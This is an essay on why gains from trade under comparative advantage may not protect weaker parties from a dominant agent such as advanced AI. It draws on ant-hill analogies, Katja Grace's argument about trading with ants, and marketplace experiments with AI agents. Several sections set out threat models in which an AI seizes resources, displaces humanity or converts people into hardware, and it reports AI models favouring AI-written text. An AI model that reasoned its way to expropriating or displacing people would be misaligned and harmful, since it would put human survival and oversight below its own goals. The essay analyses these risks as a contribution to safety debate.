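# Why gains from trade protect only the parties a dominant agent bothers to engage

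## Comparative advantage and what it leaves out

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo published the classic statement of it in 1817 to explain trade between countries. In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, some people argue that if the principle holds however wide the gap in ability, humans will always have something to sell to machines that outperform them at every task, and the machines will always have a reason to buy. The arithmetic behind the principle is sound, but whether it protects the weaker side is disputed.

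A dominant agent here is a person, state, AI system or group of AI systems far stronger and more productive than the party it meets. The weaker party is one that cannot stop the dominant agent from doing what it chooses.

### Widgets and gadgets

Suppose a machine can make 1,000 widgets or 500 gadgets in an hour, and a person can make 1 widget or 2 gadgets. The machine has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it needs fewer resources (here, less time) to produce either one. If only speed mattered, the person would have nothing to offer.

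But an hour spent making gadgets cannot also be spent making widgets. The opportunity cost of time or resources is the value of their best alternative use, and the two parties have quite different opportunity costs.

| | Widgets per hour | Gadgets per hour | What one gadget costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 500 | 2 widgets |
| Person | 1 | 2 | half a widget |

The person gives up fewer widgets to make a gadget than the machine does, which means the person has a comparative advantage in gadgets and the machine has one in widgets.

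Suppose the person spends an hour making 2 gadgets and trades them for 2 of the machine's widgets. The person saves an hour, because making those widgets alone would have taken two. The machine saves about seven seconds, because making the gadgets itself would have taken as long as making 4 widgets, and it only had to make 2.

Gains from trade are how much more the parties have together than they would have without the exchange. In this swap the gains are 3 widgets, because the machine would have had to give up 4 widgets to make the 2 gadgets itself, while the person gave up only 1. If they trade at one widget per gadget, the person gains one widget and the machine gains two. Any rate between half a widget and 2 widgets per gadget would leave both better off, and the theorem doesn't determine which rate they settle on.

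If the machine becomes a thousand times faster at making both goods, it still gives up 2 widgets for each gadget it makes, so the swap is still worthwhile. This is why the theorem appeals to people who worry about being outclassed. But the gain does not grow with the machine's output. The person can deliver only 2 gadgets an hour, so the two of them together can never gain more than 3 widgets an hour by trading. They gain nothing if both face the same opportunity costs, or if the person can make nothing that the machine wants.

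In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo supposed that a given quantity of cloth took a year's labour from 100 men in England and 90 in Portugal, while a given quantity of wine took 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needed fewer men for either good, but it still gained by making wine and buying its cloth from England.

### The theorem applied to AI

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), accepts that AI may someday be better than humans at every conceivable task but argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs. In its main example, an AI produces $1,000 of value when it uses a unit of computing power to conduct a doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI could instead use the same computing power to produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment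 gives up $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient despite producing one-fifth as much value as the AI would.

The example depends on computing power being scarce. Critics told Smith that computing power would become so cheap that nobody would have to choose between using AI for doctoring and using it for engineering. He replied that abundance makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses, so society gives up more by diverting AI to anything else. As long as somebody has to choose what to use AI for, humans keep a comparative advantage in something.

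Smith's conclusion is more modest than his title, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. When he reposted the essay two years later, he complained in the introduction that most readers had taken him to promise good jobs forever. He had claimed only that they were possible, partly because there might be limits on the total amount of AI that do not apply to humans. He makes an exception for resources that both humans and AI need, such as energy and land. He also assumes throughout that humans own the AI and collect its profits, and he lists the possibility that AI will come to own itself as something worth worrying about.

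Séb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, built an interactive demonstration of comparative advantage in 2025. It divides work between ten humans and ten AIs to maximize their total output. Even when the AIs are far better at everything, the humans still have some work, such as making craft goods and providing therapy. Krier, too, stated a limit, writing under his announcement that comparative advantage would not be enough for people to flourish and that other mechanisms would be needed. Critics objected that the demonstration fixes the number of AIs at ten, whereas in reality their owners can keep adding more.

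Smith is right on the narrow point that more machines would not abolish the gain from the widget swap. But an hour of the person's gadget-making can never earn more than 4 widgets, because the machine can make the same gadgets itself by giving up 4 widgets. If food and shelter cost the person 5 widgets an hour, the person starves even though the theorem holds. One participant in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the same objection: comparative advantage guarantees work, but not work that pays enough to eat. Another participant knew of nobody who disputed this as mathematics, and thought the real question was how cheap and plentiful AI labour would become.

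Other writing on jobs reaches the same conclusion. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the theorem would still hold if people kept an advantage in only a handful of leftover tasks, at a fraction of today's wages. A 2026 article on the economics site Econlib is mostly optimistic, on the grounds that physical limits and rising demand will keep computing power scarce. But it concedes that the theorem leaves open how the two sides share the gains, and it cites a 2025 model by Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. The 4-widget ceiling is a small version of that result.

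### What the theorem takes for granted

All of this concerns the terms on which a weaker party trades. A harder problem is whether the dominant agent needs to trade at all.

When economists say that both sides gain from trade, they mean that each is better off than it would be on its own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says this comparison requires that each partner own itself and be able to refuse the deal and be left alone. A party's outside option is what it gets if no deal is made. In Ricardo's example, the outside option is self-sufficiency, so without a deal Portugal weaves its own cloth instead of buying it from England.

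The essay then imagines a mirror universe in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator should still assign workers by comparative advantage, because that produces the most cloth and wine. But whether the arrangement is good for the Portuguese now depends on the dictator's preferences, and their only alternative is death. Similarly, in the widget example, a machine that owned the person would still have the person make gadgets, but it would have no reason to give the person 2 widgets for them if 1 was enough to keep the work going. Comparative advantage is a rule for dividing labour efficiently, and it applies whether the workers are enslaved or trade freely.

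The theorem also leaves out transaction costs and what else the stronger side could do with the weaker side's resources. Participants in the AI debate spotted both omissions early. In October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which attacked the view that humans would probably not survive an advanced AI without a provably friendly design. In the LessWrong thread about his essay, one commenter suggested that a sufficiently clever AI should understand comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better at everything cannot do everything, the commenter reasoned, so it could still be better off trading with people for certain goods.

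A reply named two hidden assumptions. One was that transaction costs (the time and resources spent finding a partner, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing a deal) are too small to cancel the gain from trade. A superintelligence might use more resources sending a request to slow-thinking humans and letting its own processes idle until they answered than it would use doing the job itself. The other was that the stronger party cannot build a more desirable partner out of the weaker one's component parts. The reply cited a commenter called Nesov, who had explained that comparative advantage is a reason to prefer trading with inefficient agents to ignoring them, but that a stronger party able to convert them into something else must also compare trading with converting. If conversion takes few resources and the product is much more efficient, conversion wins. Nesov added that people today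 mostly lack this option, so economists can reasonably leave it out. The commenter who had raised comparative advantage agreed that it would stop being relevant if an AI could turn human beings into computing hardware.

Ricardo noticed a mild form of the same problem. English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if the capital and labour that made English cloth moved to Portugal and made it there. He thought people's reluctance to leave home or to send their money out of their sight prevented this. By his figures, supplying each country with one lot of cloth and one of wine takes 390 men under self-sufficiency, 360 with specialisation and trade, and 340 if everything is made in Portugal and English workers become as productive there as the Portuguese. In this example the workers move along with the capital, whereas a weaker party whose land or energy passes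 to a dominant agent has no assurance that it will be taken along too.

In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, works through a standard example of comparative advantage with hot dogs and buns. He then points out that the arithmetic assumes "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". That assumption can fail for a horse, because hay costs money and feeding the horse enough to keep it alive is not always profitable.

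### Trade, take, displace or ignore

A dominant agent that meets a weaker party can do four things. It can trade, which requires engagement, meaning that it treats the other party as someone to make a deal with. It can expropriate, taking what the other party owns or produces without paying. It can displace the other party, harming it as a side effect of using the place or the resources for something else. Or it can ignore the other party and leave it as it was. In the widget example, the machine might swap widgets for gadgets, seize the gadgets, flatten the workshop to make room for a warehouse, or carry on making its own gadgets while the person does the same.

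The theorem of comparative advantage implies that a dominant agent does better by trading with a weaker party than by ignoring it. It doesn't establish whether either option is better for the agent than taking the weaker party's resources or displacing it, which are the two options that do the harm.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. The AI prefers this to no trade, but it would much prefer to dispossess the person, because it could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one.

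A dominant agent may still choose to trade with weaker parties rather than take what they have. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that he had shown only that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee humans' safety. To show that AIs will not trade with humans, one of them argued, he would also have to show that killing or robbing humans takes fewer resources than trading with them, and humans can fight back. Others answered that an AI with sufficiently advanced technology would need almost no resources to do it. The objection is logically correct, because an agent gains by taking only if what it seizes is worth more than the resources it uses plus the trade it gives up, and the theorem does not give these amounts. Several readers also thought that AIs might spare humanity because they cared about it a little, but that protection would not come from trade.

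### When a possible gain protects anyone

For gains from trade to keep a weaker party safe, four conditions must hold together:

1. The dominant agent notices the weaker party, and notices it as a possible partner.
2. The two can understand each other well enough to make a deal. This depends on legibility, meaning how easily an outsider can learn what a party wants, can do and will stick to.
3. The dominant agent's gain from the deal exceeds its cost of dealing. In the widget example the machine has at most 3 widgets an hour to set against that cost, and it gets those only by driving the person down to the worst acceptable price.
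4. The dominant agent has no better use for what the weaker party owns or occupies, once it has counted the cost of getting hold of it.

If only the third condition fails, the dominant agent has no reason to trade or interfere, and the weaker party loses a customer. If the fourth fails, the weaker party may lose everything, even if the two sides understand each other well and could have traded at little cost. Failing to notice the weaker party does no harm until the dominant agent wants the weaker party's land.

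The conditions are also not independent. A more capable dominant agent should be quicker to notice others, better at understanding them and easier to deal with, all of which favours trade. But it also has more uses for land, energy and materials, and can seize them more easily.

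## The ant hill under the highway, and what it takes to be noticed

People who fear advanced AI usually compare it to a builder whose dam or road destroys an ant hill, although the builder wished the ants no harm. They seldom picture it turning down a trade. The comparison is more than a century old, and its details vary from speaker to speaker. An important difference here is that the builders see the ants in some versions and may not in others.

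### Martians, dams and roads

In H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians overrun the south of England. In the chapter *The Man on Putney Hill*, a surviving artilleryman tells the narrator that this was never a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". Ants build cities and have wars and revolutions, he says, "until the men want them out of the way", and then they go. But he thinks the comparison is flawed, because the Martians want people for food. "We're eatable ants," he adds. He expects them to cage the best specimens, keep a few as pets and perhaps train some to hunt the rest. Seizing people for their bodies is closer to expropriation than to the displacement that ordinary ants suffer.

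The AI version spread in October 2015, when the physicist Stephen Hawking answered readers' questions on Reddit. Max Tegmark (2015) reproduced the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank he co-founded and Hawking advised. A teacher of AI had complained that the press made Hawking sound afraid of "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the press got it wrong. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project might not hate ants, he explained, but if the water is going to cover an anthill, "too bad for the ants". He reused the passage almost word for word in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of his last book, published posthumously. The Washington Times (2018) covered the book the week it came out.

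Tegmark told the same story that month in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. The person running the power plant discovers the anthill just before turning on the water, and floods it anyway. Tegmark explained that "your goals weren't aligned with the goals of the ants" and that you were stronger. It is unclear which of the two men had the idea first.

In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) gave a version of the ant example set at a building site. We step over ants on the sidewalk, he said, but when they seriously get in the way of something we want, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He feared that machines far more competent than people would treat us with the same disregard if their goals differed even slightly from ours.

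Elon Musk compared humanity to an ant hill in the path of a new road in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine. Ducharme (2018) reported on the film that April in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, and GearBrain's *Elon Musk is warning about AI. Again* quotes the passage. Musk said that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity if it stood in the way, "as a matter of course, without even thinking about it". He added, "We're just building a road. And so goodbye ant hill." Quote Project, a collection of quotations, attributes an undated version with a ten-lane highway to the physicist Michio Kaku.

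Musk used to say AI would treat people like house cats, as the journalist Kara Swisher reminded him in an exchange reproduced in *Elon Musk Podcast*, a post by Tony on a City University of New York blog. That was a much kinder forecast, because a house cat has an owner who has noticed it and pays for its food. Musk answered that he had only meant the anthill to show that AI could destroy people without hating them, and added, "It's a risk not a prediction."

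All these speakers wanted to show that great harm can happen without malice. None of them was discussing trade, so anyone who uses the ant hill to rebut comparative advantage has to add some steps to the argument.

They also differ on what the builder knows. Tegmark's plant manager has seen the ants. Harris's builders know about ants in general and deal with them when they get in the way. Hawking doesn't specify. Musk's "without even thinking about it" comes closest to inattention, though a driver can see something and flatten it without thinking. *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, Robert Hart's essay in Undark, describes Hawking's engineers as people who "don't care or even notice", but Hart added "or even notice". That addition changes the remedy. If the engineers would have cared had they known, a signpost next to the mound would save the ants, but it wouldn't stop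 Tegmark's plant manager, who already knows they are there.

### Four ways to lose the mound

Suppose ants could talk, and the colony in one mound could do a job worth $500 to a road builder. Explaining the offer and agreeing terms would cost the builder $50. In return, the ants ask only that the road go round their mound, which would add $100 to the bill. The builder would be $350 better off dealing with the ants than paving over them, so the mound would survive.

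Each of the lower rows in this table changes one fact and leaves the others alone.

| What changes | What a deal is worth to the builder, compared with paving | What happens to the mound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $350 | The road goes round it |
| Nobody looks at the route | $350, but the builder never learns of it | Paved over |
| Ants and builder share no language | Nothing, as no deal is possible | Paved over |
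| The job is worth $40 instead of $500 | A loss of $110 | Paved over |
| Going round costs $10,000 instead of $100 | A loss of $9,550 | Paved over |

Four different failures end in the same flattened mound, and nobody looking at it could tell which one had occurred. A survey of the route would save the ants that nobody noticed, and a translator would save the ants that nobody could talk to. Neither would help a colony whose work is worth $40, and nor would free negotiation, because $40 doesn't pay for the detour. The ants facing a $10,000 detour lose their colony even though it is visible, profitable and able to communicate.

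The $100 cost of the detour is too small to matter while the builder expects $450 from the deal. If the deal falls through for any reason, saving $100 is enough reason to pave over the mound. If the mound stood well away from the route, the unnoticed ants would miss out on a contract but keep their home.

Most of the famous versions belong in the bottom row. To spare the ants, the manager would have to give up a power plant, or the architect a building, and no colony could offer anything to match. Harris and Tegmark both also mention sidewalks, where people don't go out of their way to crush ants and sometimes take trouble to avoid it. Nobody trades with these ants either, but mild goodwill protects them because sparing them takes only a longer stride. The same goodwill would not protect a colony at the dam, because sparing it would mean giving up the power plant.

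### One mound and twenty quadrillion ants

Schultheiss and colleagues, in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. By the same estimate, ants outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. People have long destroyed ant nests by ploughing, flooding and paving the ground. Ants as a group have plainly survived this, although a global total can hide the loss of particular species.

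They managed this without trading, because builders want only some of the ground and ants can live in much of the rest. The comparison therefore depicts one displaced colony within a thriving group, but Musk's sentence puts all of humanity in the place of that colony. For people to fare like the ants in his story, the dominant agent's projects would have to cover most of the places where people live, or use up something that everyone needs.

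Hawking gave an argument for expecting that, but not in the ant passage. A biologist asked him why an AI should compete for resources, given that living things do so only because evolution selected them for it. Hawking conceded that a designed AI could have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the view that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gather more resources, because both help with almost any other goal. "This can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away," he concluded. This argument gives a reason to expect a great many dams rather than one. Someone who rejects it can accept the ant analogy and still expect humanity to do about as well as ants have.

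That would be little comfort to the people living on the site of the dam, just as the total number of ants doesn't help a colony flooded by it.

### The price of a look

Overlooking someone can be sensible. In the standard account, *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims treats attention as a limited capacity for processing information. People have to choose which facts to take in, and they do best to leave many out, even facts that anyone could look up for free. His model measures information in bits and lets people choose how closely to look at each thing.

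A much cruder rule is enough for the question of who gets noticed. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate turns out to offer a worthwhile deal, *V* the value of that deal, and *c* the cost of finding out. An agent should examine the candidate only if

*p* × *V* > *c*

If a candidate has a 1% chance of offering a deal worth $50, looking at it is worth 50 cents on average. If looking costs $1, the agent loses an average of 50 cents each time, so it should not look. It then misses the one candidate in a hundred that had such a deal to offer, and neither side finds out.

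AI thinking is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They estimate that this price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

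A 13-fold cut takes the cost of the look from $1 to 7.7 cents. The look is still worth 50 cents on average, so the agent should now examine this candidate and every other one like it. The cost would have fallen below 50 cents after little more than three months. The exact pace hardly matters to this result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that run from about threefold a year, on a set of competition mathematics problems, to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. Even at threefold, the look would cost around 31 to 33 cents after a year and would be worth making.

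There are reasons to discount this a little. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and they find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, at about 4.7-fold a year after two years. A commenter, Mira, objected that finished work also needs retries, checking and human sign-off, and guessed that the cost of all this falls much more slowly. Assessing a stranger as a business partner seems closer to the work Mira describes than to a science test.

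A more serious problem is that *V*, the value of the deal, may be falling too. Suppose the $50 is what the agent would have spent on computing power to do the job itself. The same 13-fold fall then cuts *V* to $3.85. A 1% chance of $3.85 is worth 3.85 cents, but looking costs 7.7 cents, so the agent still doesn't look. Cheaper thinking gets a weaker party noticed only if that party has something thinking cannot replace, such as land, materials, legal permission or knowledge that nobody else holds, and a dominant agent might rather take some of these than buy them.

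This is a problem for anyone who hopes trade will protect them. Noah Smith's case for human jobs depends on computing power staying scarce. If it does, a machine uses up something valuable each time it considers a human as a trading partner. If computing power becomes so plentiful that the machine gives up almost nothing by considering one, the work people could do in its place is also worth very little.

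The rule also requires the agent to guess *p* before looking. An agent that puts the chance at one in ten thousand values a look at half a cent, so it still doesn't look when looking costs 7.7 cents. If the guess is wrong, the agent can't find out, because it doesn't look. The price of looking would have to fall 200-fold from the original dollar before the agent checked, which would take a little over two years at Epoch's average rate.

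A dominant agent that looks may find things to take as well as deals to make, and the rule as written includes only the deals. Wells's artilleryman understands this and tries to keep *p* × *V* as low as he can. He plans to live in the drains under London, steal nothing, and let the Martians take the survivors for "harmless vermin". This is a reasonable policy for anyone whose land is worth more than their services, but it becomes harder to carry out when looking takes less effort.

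### Whom AI agents consider

Some evidence already exists on how AI agents choose their trading partners. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents shop for customers and other AI agents sell for businesses. In the larger version, 300 businesses compete to serve 100 customers, who want things like a plate of flautas from somewhere with outdoor seating. A purchase has value only if it meets every requirement. The researchers scored each market by the value to customers of the orders that met their needs, minus the prices they paid.

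The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave each shopping agent the three businesses that best suited its customer. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, although the leading commercial models still beat a random pick among restaurants with the right dishes.

When the agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses on the list, however long it was. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them but did no better. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave speed of reply an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality.

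This behaviour is strange under the simple rule, because another message took the agents almost no effort and the businesses were already on the list. The agents seem to have had trouble handling the answers. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list led agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which cluttered their working memory and made a poor offer more likely to arrive first. That explanation is closer to Sims's limited capacity than to a one-dollar charge for looking. This kind of limit can remain even when looking is almost free.

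The first-offer habit is the most worrying finding for human sellers. A person who takes an hour to answer would lose the sale to software that answers in seconds, even if the agent had noticed them, written to them and would have liked their price. This is an inference, because the experiment had no human sellers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more patient.

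How an offer is written seems to matter too. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Laurito and five colleagues asked language models to choose between items described by a person and items described by a model. The models tended to choose those with model-written descriptions. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang studied the same bias in recruitment, where applicants now use models to write their résumés and employers use models to screen them.

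People are still noticed under a bias of this sort, but some get less consideration than their offers deserve. A person can get around the bias fairly easily by having a model rewrite the offer. But the weaker party then needs a machine's help to get fair consideration from a machine, and people who can't get that help, or don't know they need it, rank lower.

### Would a very capable AI overlook people?

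An engineer can miss an anthill because ants are small, silent and mostly underground, and because they had no part in designing the dam. People build and run AI systems and wrote much of the text those systems learned from, so an AI able to dominate humanity would almost certainly know that humanity exists. Harris estimated that a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers, but running a million times faster, would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. Whether or not that figure is right, a machine that fast would have time to check what it was about to build over.

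But an agent can know that humans exist without considering any one of them as a supplier. A shopping agent can have 300 businesses within reach and read only the first offer it receives. Similarly, if a dominant agent is made up of many AI systems, one system could know who lives on a piece of land while another clears it. In both cases, a capable agent fails to notice someone. The shopping agent's failure loses a business a sale. Clearing inhabited land is much more dangerous, but better communication between the systems would prevent it, and a capable group has its own reasons to want that.

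As machines do more of the buying, many people will probably lose business because the machines don't notice them. If a very capable AI destroys someone's home, a failure to notice is much less likely to be the reason. Of the builders in these stories, the one to worry about is Tegmark's, who finds the anthill in time to spare it and floods it anyway.

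## Why people do not trade with ants

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humanity often get the answer "We don't trade with ants." Unlike the stories about dams and highways, this answer is about trade. It implies that the strong gain nothing from trading with the very weak. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, took the answer literally in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) and asked what stops us. Grace argues that ants could do a lot of work worth paying for, and that people don't hire them because nobody can explain the job to them.

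### The price of a million ants

Grace suspects that people who give this answer think ants have nothing of value, and that anyone who did want their property would simply take it. She summarizes this view as "Why negotiate when you can steal?" She thinks it mistakes trade for a swap of things that already exist. A person can take the dirt and crumbs that ants own, but ants could sell their work. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, chase other insects off crops, or dig a channel for a garden pipe so that nobody had to dig up the garden. A person could get almost none of this work by force, because dead ants can't do it.

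Stealing from ants is worthwhile when their work produces something people can carry off. For example, ants gather the seeds of rooibos, the South African tea plant, and people have raided ant nests for them.

Grace then estimated a wage. An ant eats about 2 mg of food a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kg, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar or something similarly priced. Ants that forage freely usually collect more than they eat, to support others in the colony, so she raised the offer to $5 to tempt them away.

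To guess what $5 would buy, Grace considered meat ants, which need weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a 1.5 kg bandicoot, a small Australian marsupial, it moves about 70 g a day. She guessed that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than one torn-up bread roll, or about 50 g, so a colony could clear the floor for about $5 a day. She found that light cleaning in the United States costs an average of $35 an hour, so $5 would pay a human cleaner for less than nine minutes.

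The estimate is rough and may overstate how much the ants would need. At 2 mg per ant, 70 g of meat feeds only 35,000 ants. If the bandicoot was all the colony ate, a crew big enough for the cafeteria would need about 18 cents a day instead of $5. But ants would leave the mud and spilled coffee, and few customers would want to watch them work. Grace chose the cafeteria as one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage. Pipes and skyscrapers are much harder than a cafeteria for people to clean, but probably about the same for ants.

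### The smallest possible deal

If the work is worth more than the sugar, something else must prevent the trade. Grace argues that the obstacle is our inability to communicate with ants. People can't tell ants which floor to clean or make them understand that they would get sugar in return. She allows that the problem may go beyond language, since ants may lack the necessary concepts, and an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to honour an agreement it made five minutes earlier.

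Some deals with ants would require very little communication. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, or just save them from slaughter, both sides would gain. The ants would only need to understand that if they moved from a certain place, a certain consequence would follow. They wouldn't need to know what a house is or why people mind having them in the kitchen.

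Grace uses this deal to answer people who expect an advanced AI to be as unable to communicate with humans as humans are with ants. Such an AI might have thousands of concepts that no person could follow, but "go over there and we won't kill you" requires none of them. She writes that our relationship to the AI would resemble ants' relationship to us only if people were better than the AI at many tasks and the AI were willing to pay well for that work, but could not tell us so or even warn us to get out of the way. She thinks this clearly won't happen, because AI systems can talk to us.

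The small deal, in which the ants agree to leave, protects them less than it seems to. A householder gains from it because getting rid of ants in a kitchen takes traps and effort. A road builder gains nothing when ants leave their mound, because a bulldozer flattens a full mound as easily as an empty one. The offer is worth only as much as the trouble of removing the ants. Even when the deal saves their lives, they still have to give up the house.

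People might also refuse to give the ants food in return for leaving. One reader of Grace's essay compared the talking ants to people who move into a country without permission. When told to leave or die, they point out that killing them would cost $20,000 and offer to go for $1,000. The reader expected the country to reject this as extortion, and it would have good reason to, since paying one group invites the next. Another reader thought the ants would be back within a week. The householder would then get only a few days without ants, which is worth much less than a plate of honey if the honey also helps the colony grow.

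### What Grace concedes

In one respect, the comparison overstates how useful humans would be to AI. Ants can do many things that people can't, but Grace accepts that AI systems will probably at some point do everything humans do, and that people will then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She adds that AI could become very powerful before that happens, in which case people might keep some niche jobs for a while.

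Rob Bensinger, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that AI would ever be strong enough to take control but still too weak to gain from phasing humans out. He argued that if an AI keeps people around only because their arms can carry things and their brains can solve problems, it will eventually replace them with something better. A commenter called Teddy replied that AI at the time could do nothing without humans, and that nobody had yet explained how it would end that dependence.

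Neither Grace nor Bensinger shows whether an AI would be able to take control before it could run the world's mines, factories and power stations. These abilities are different and could come in either order. But Bensinger's doubt matters more for anyone who wants lasting safety, because even on Grace's account the niche jobs are temporary.

She also considers the reply that a creature nobody can talk to is just one kind of useless creature, so our treatment of ants still shows how the powerful treat the useless. She finds this "sort of right", but she mainly answers that a creature with no skills can still be worth talking to, because it can move when asked. This is the small deal again, and it is worth something only to an agent that would otherwise have to go to some trouble.

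### Blood for mosquitoes

Mosquitoes are a better test than ants of whether people would trade with insects if they could. In a 2025 online argument about Séb Krier's demonstration of comparative advantage, one participant proposed giving mosquitoes large quantities of stored blood if they stopped biting humans. Blood from cattle or pigs would suit most species. The mosquitoes would get a reliable food supply, and people would avoid bites and many tropical diseases. The participant argued that feeding the mosquitoes would cost less than wiping them out, even for someone who gave their welfare no weight. The deal fails because mosquitoes cannot make agreements, and the difference in power has little to do with it.

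Another participant replied that people will soon be powerful enough to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if mosquitoes could bargain. The first participant answered that technology should also make stored blood cheaper. Anyone who expects people to kill mosquitoes rather than trade with them has to explain why killing will get cheaper faster than stored blood.

This is correct but incomplete. The other side pointed out that eradicating mosquitoes costs money once, while supplying them with blood costs money every year. Suppose the blood costs $1 billion a year. At 5% interest, a $20 billion fund would pay for it permanently, so eradication is cheaper if it costs less than $20 billion. If new technology halves both costs, the choice stays the same. But eradication has to become cheaper than the fund only once, because afterward no mosquitoes are left to benefit if blood gets cheaper.

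In a trade with humans, mosquitoes could also offer to stop biting. Humans may have no similar offer to make to an AI, because they may be unable to harm it, and they take up land and energy that it might want for other purposes.

### Could talking ants follow instructions?

The critic whose post had started the 2025 argument thought Grace's essay was unusually weak. The critic argued that ants with a language would still do the same things every day, and couldn't take on a new job just from having it described to them. Grace had suggested using ants as spies, but an ant couldn't report whether China was building new submarines, because it couldn't understand what it was looking for. Humans might be just as unable to understand what a superintelligence wanted of them.

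Grace had partly allowed for this when she mentioned missing concepts and memory. Another reader estimated that many of the jobs on her list would need only about a dog's level of understanding. A dog can learn to respond to a particular smell, which is enough for finding leaks or smoke. People understand far more than dogs, so even if a superintelligence had thousands of tasks that no human could follow, there would be others that humans could. But people train dogs to detect smoke without the dogs' agreement, so this isn't trade.

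The more damaging objection would apply even to ants that understood everything. One reader of Grace's essay listed four requirements for trade with a colony: easy communication, ants that keep their bargains, reliable work, and no technology that could do the same work with fewer resources. Breeding or engineering ants that eat less and demand a smaller share counts as such a technology. The reader thought that trade between people and a superintelligence fails the last requirement. The machines in *The Matrix*, which get electricity from captive humans, could instead have paid volunteers to pedal generators. Plenty of humans would have understood the offer, but there are much better ways to make electricity.

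In Grace's example, the ants need $3 a day to live. If a swarm of tiny robots could clean the cafeteria for $2, the owner would not pay the ants enough to live on, however well they could communicate. Ant labour looks attractive only because people can't yet build reliable robots that small. The 2025 critic expected a superintelligence to have no such difficulty building a replacement for a human. Like the person in the widget example, the ants could starve despite having a comparative advantage in something.

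### Honeyguides, macaques and orchard ants

If communication is the main barrier, something like trade should appear where people and animals can signal to each other, and in a few places it does. A full deal would have an offer, an acceptance by a party that could have refused, and, if the two sides don't hand over their shares at the same time, a promise.

The greater honeyguide, an African bird, leads people to wild bees' nests. As *Guides and cheats* (2023) explains, the bird can find a nest but can hardly get at the wax until someone subdues the bees and breaks the nest open. The people take the honey and the bird eats wax.

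Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested a call that honey-hunters in Mozambique use to get help from honeyguides. Compared with other human or animal sounds of similar loudness, the call raised the chance of being guided by a bird from 33% to about 66%, and the chance of finding a nest this way from 17% to 54%. The birds also call to attract people (University of Cambridge, *How honeyguide birds talk to people*, 2016), so either side can make the first move and either can ignore the other. This exchange is quite close to an offer and an acceptance. The results support Grace, since a better signal produced more cooperation.

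Promises to animals are harder to find, but *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025) reports that hunters there tell the bird they will save some for it. Of the 80 hunters surveyed, 77 had used honeyguides. Thirty of those 77 said a bird had led them to another animal, most often a snake or an antelope, and 27 of the 30 believed it had done so on purpose.

If the birds did this to hunters who had left them no wax, they would have a way to enforce the promise. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) examined that idea with records of hunts by Yao honey-hunters in Mozambique. Punishment should tend to follow a hunt that left the bird with nothing, but the paper concluded that punishment probably wasn't the explanation. The bird that guided the hunters doesn't reliably get the wax either, because other honeyguides come and feed once the people have gone. The arrangement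 seems to last because the two sides want different parts of the nest, so the hunter gives up little by leaving the bird its share.

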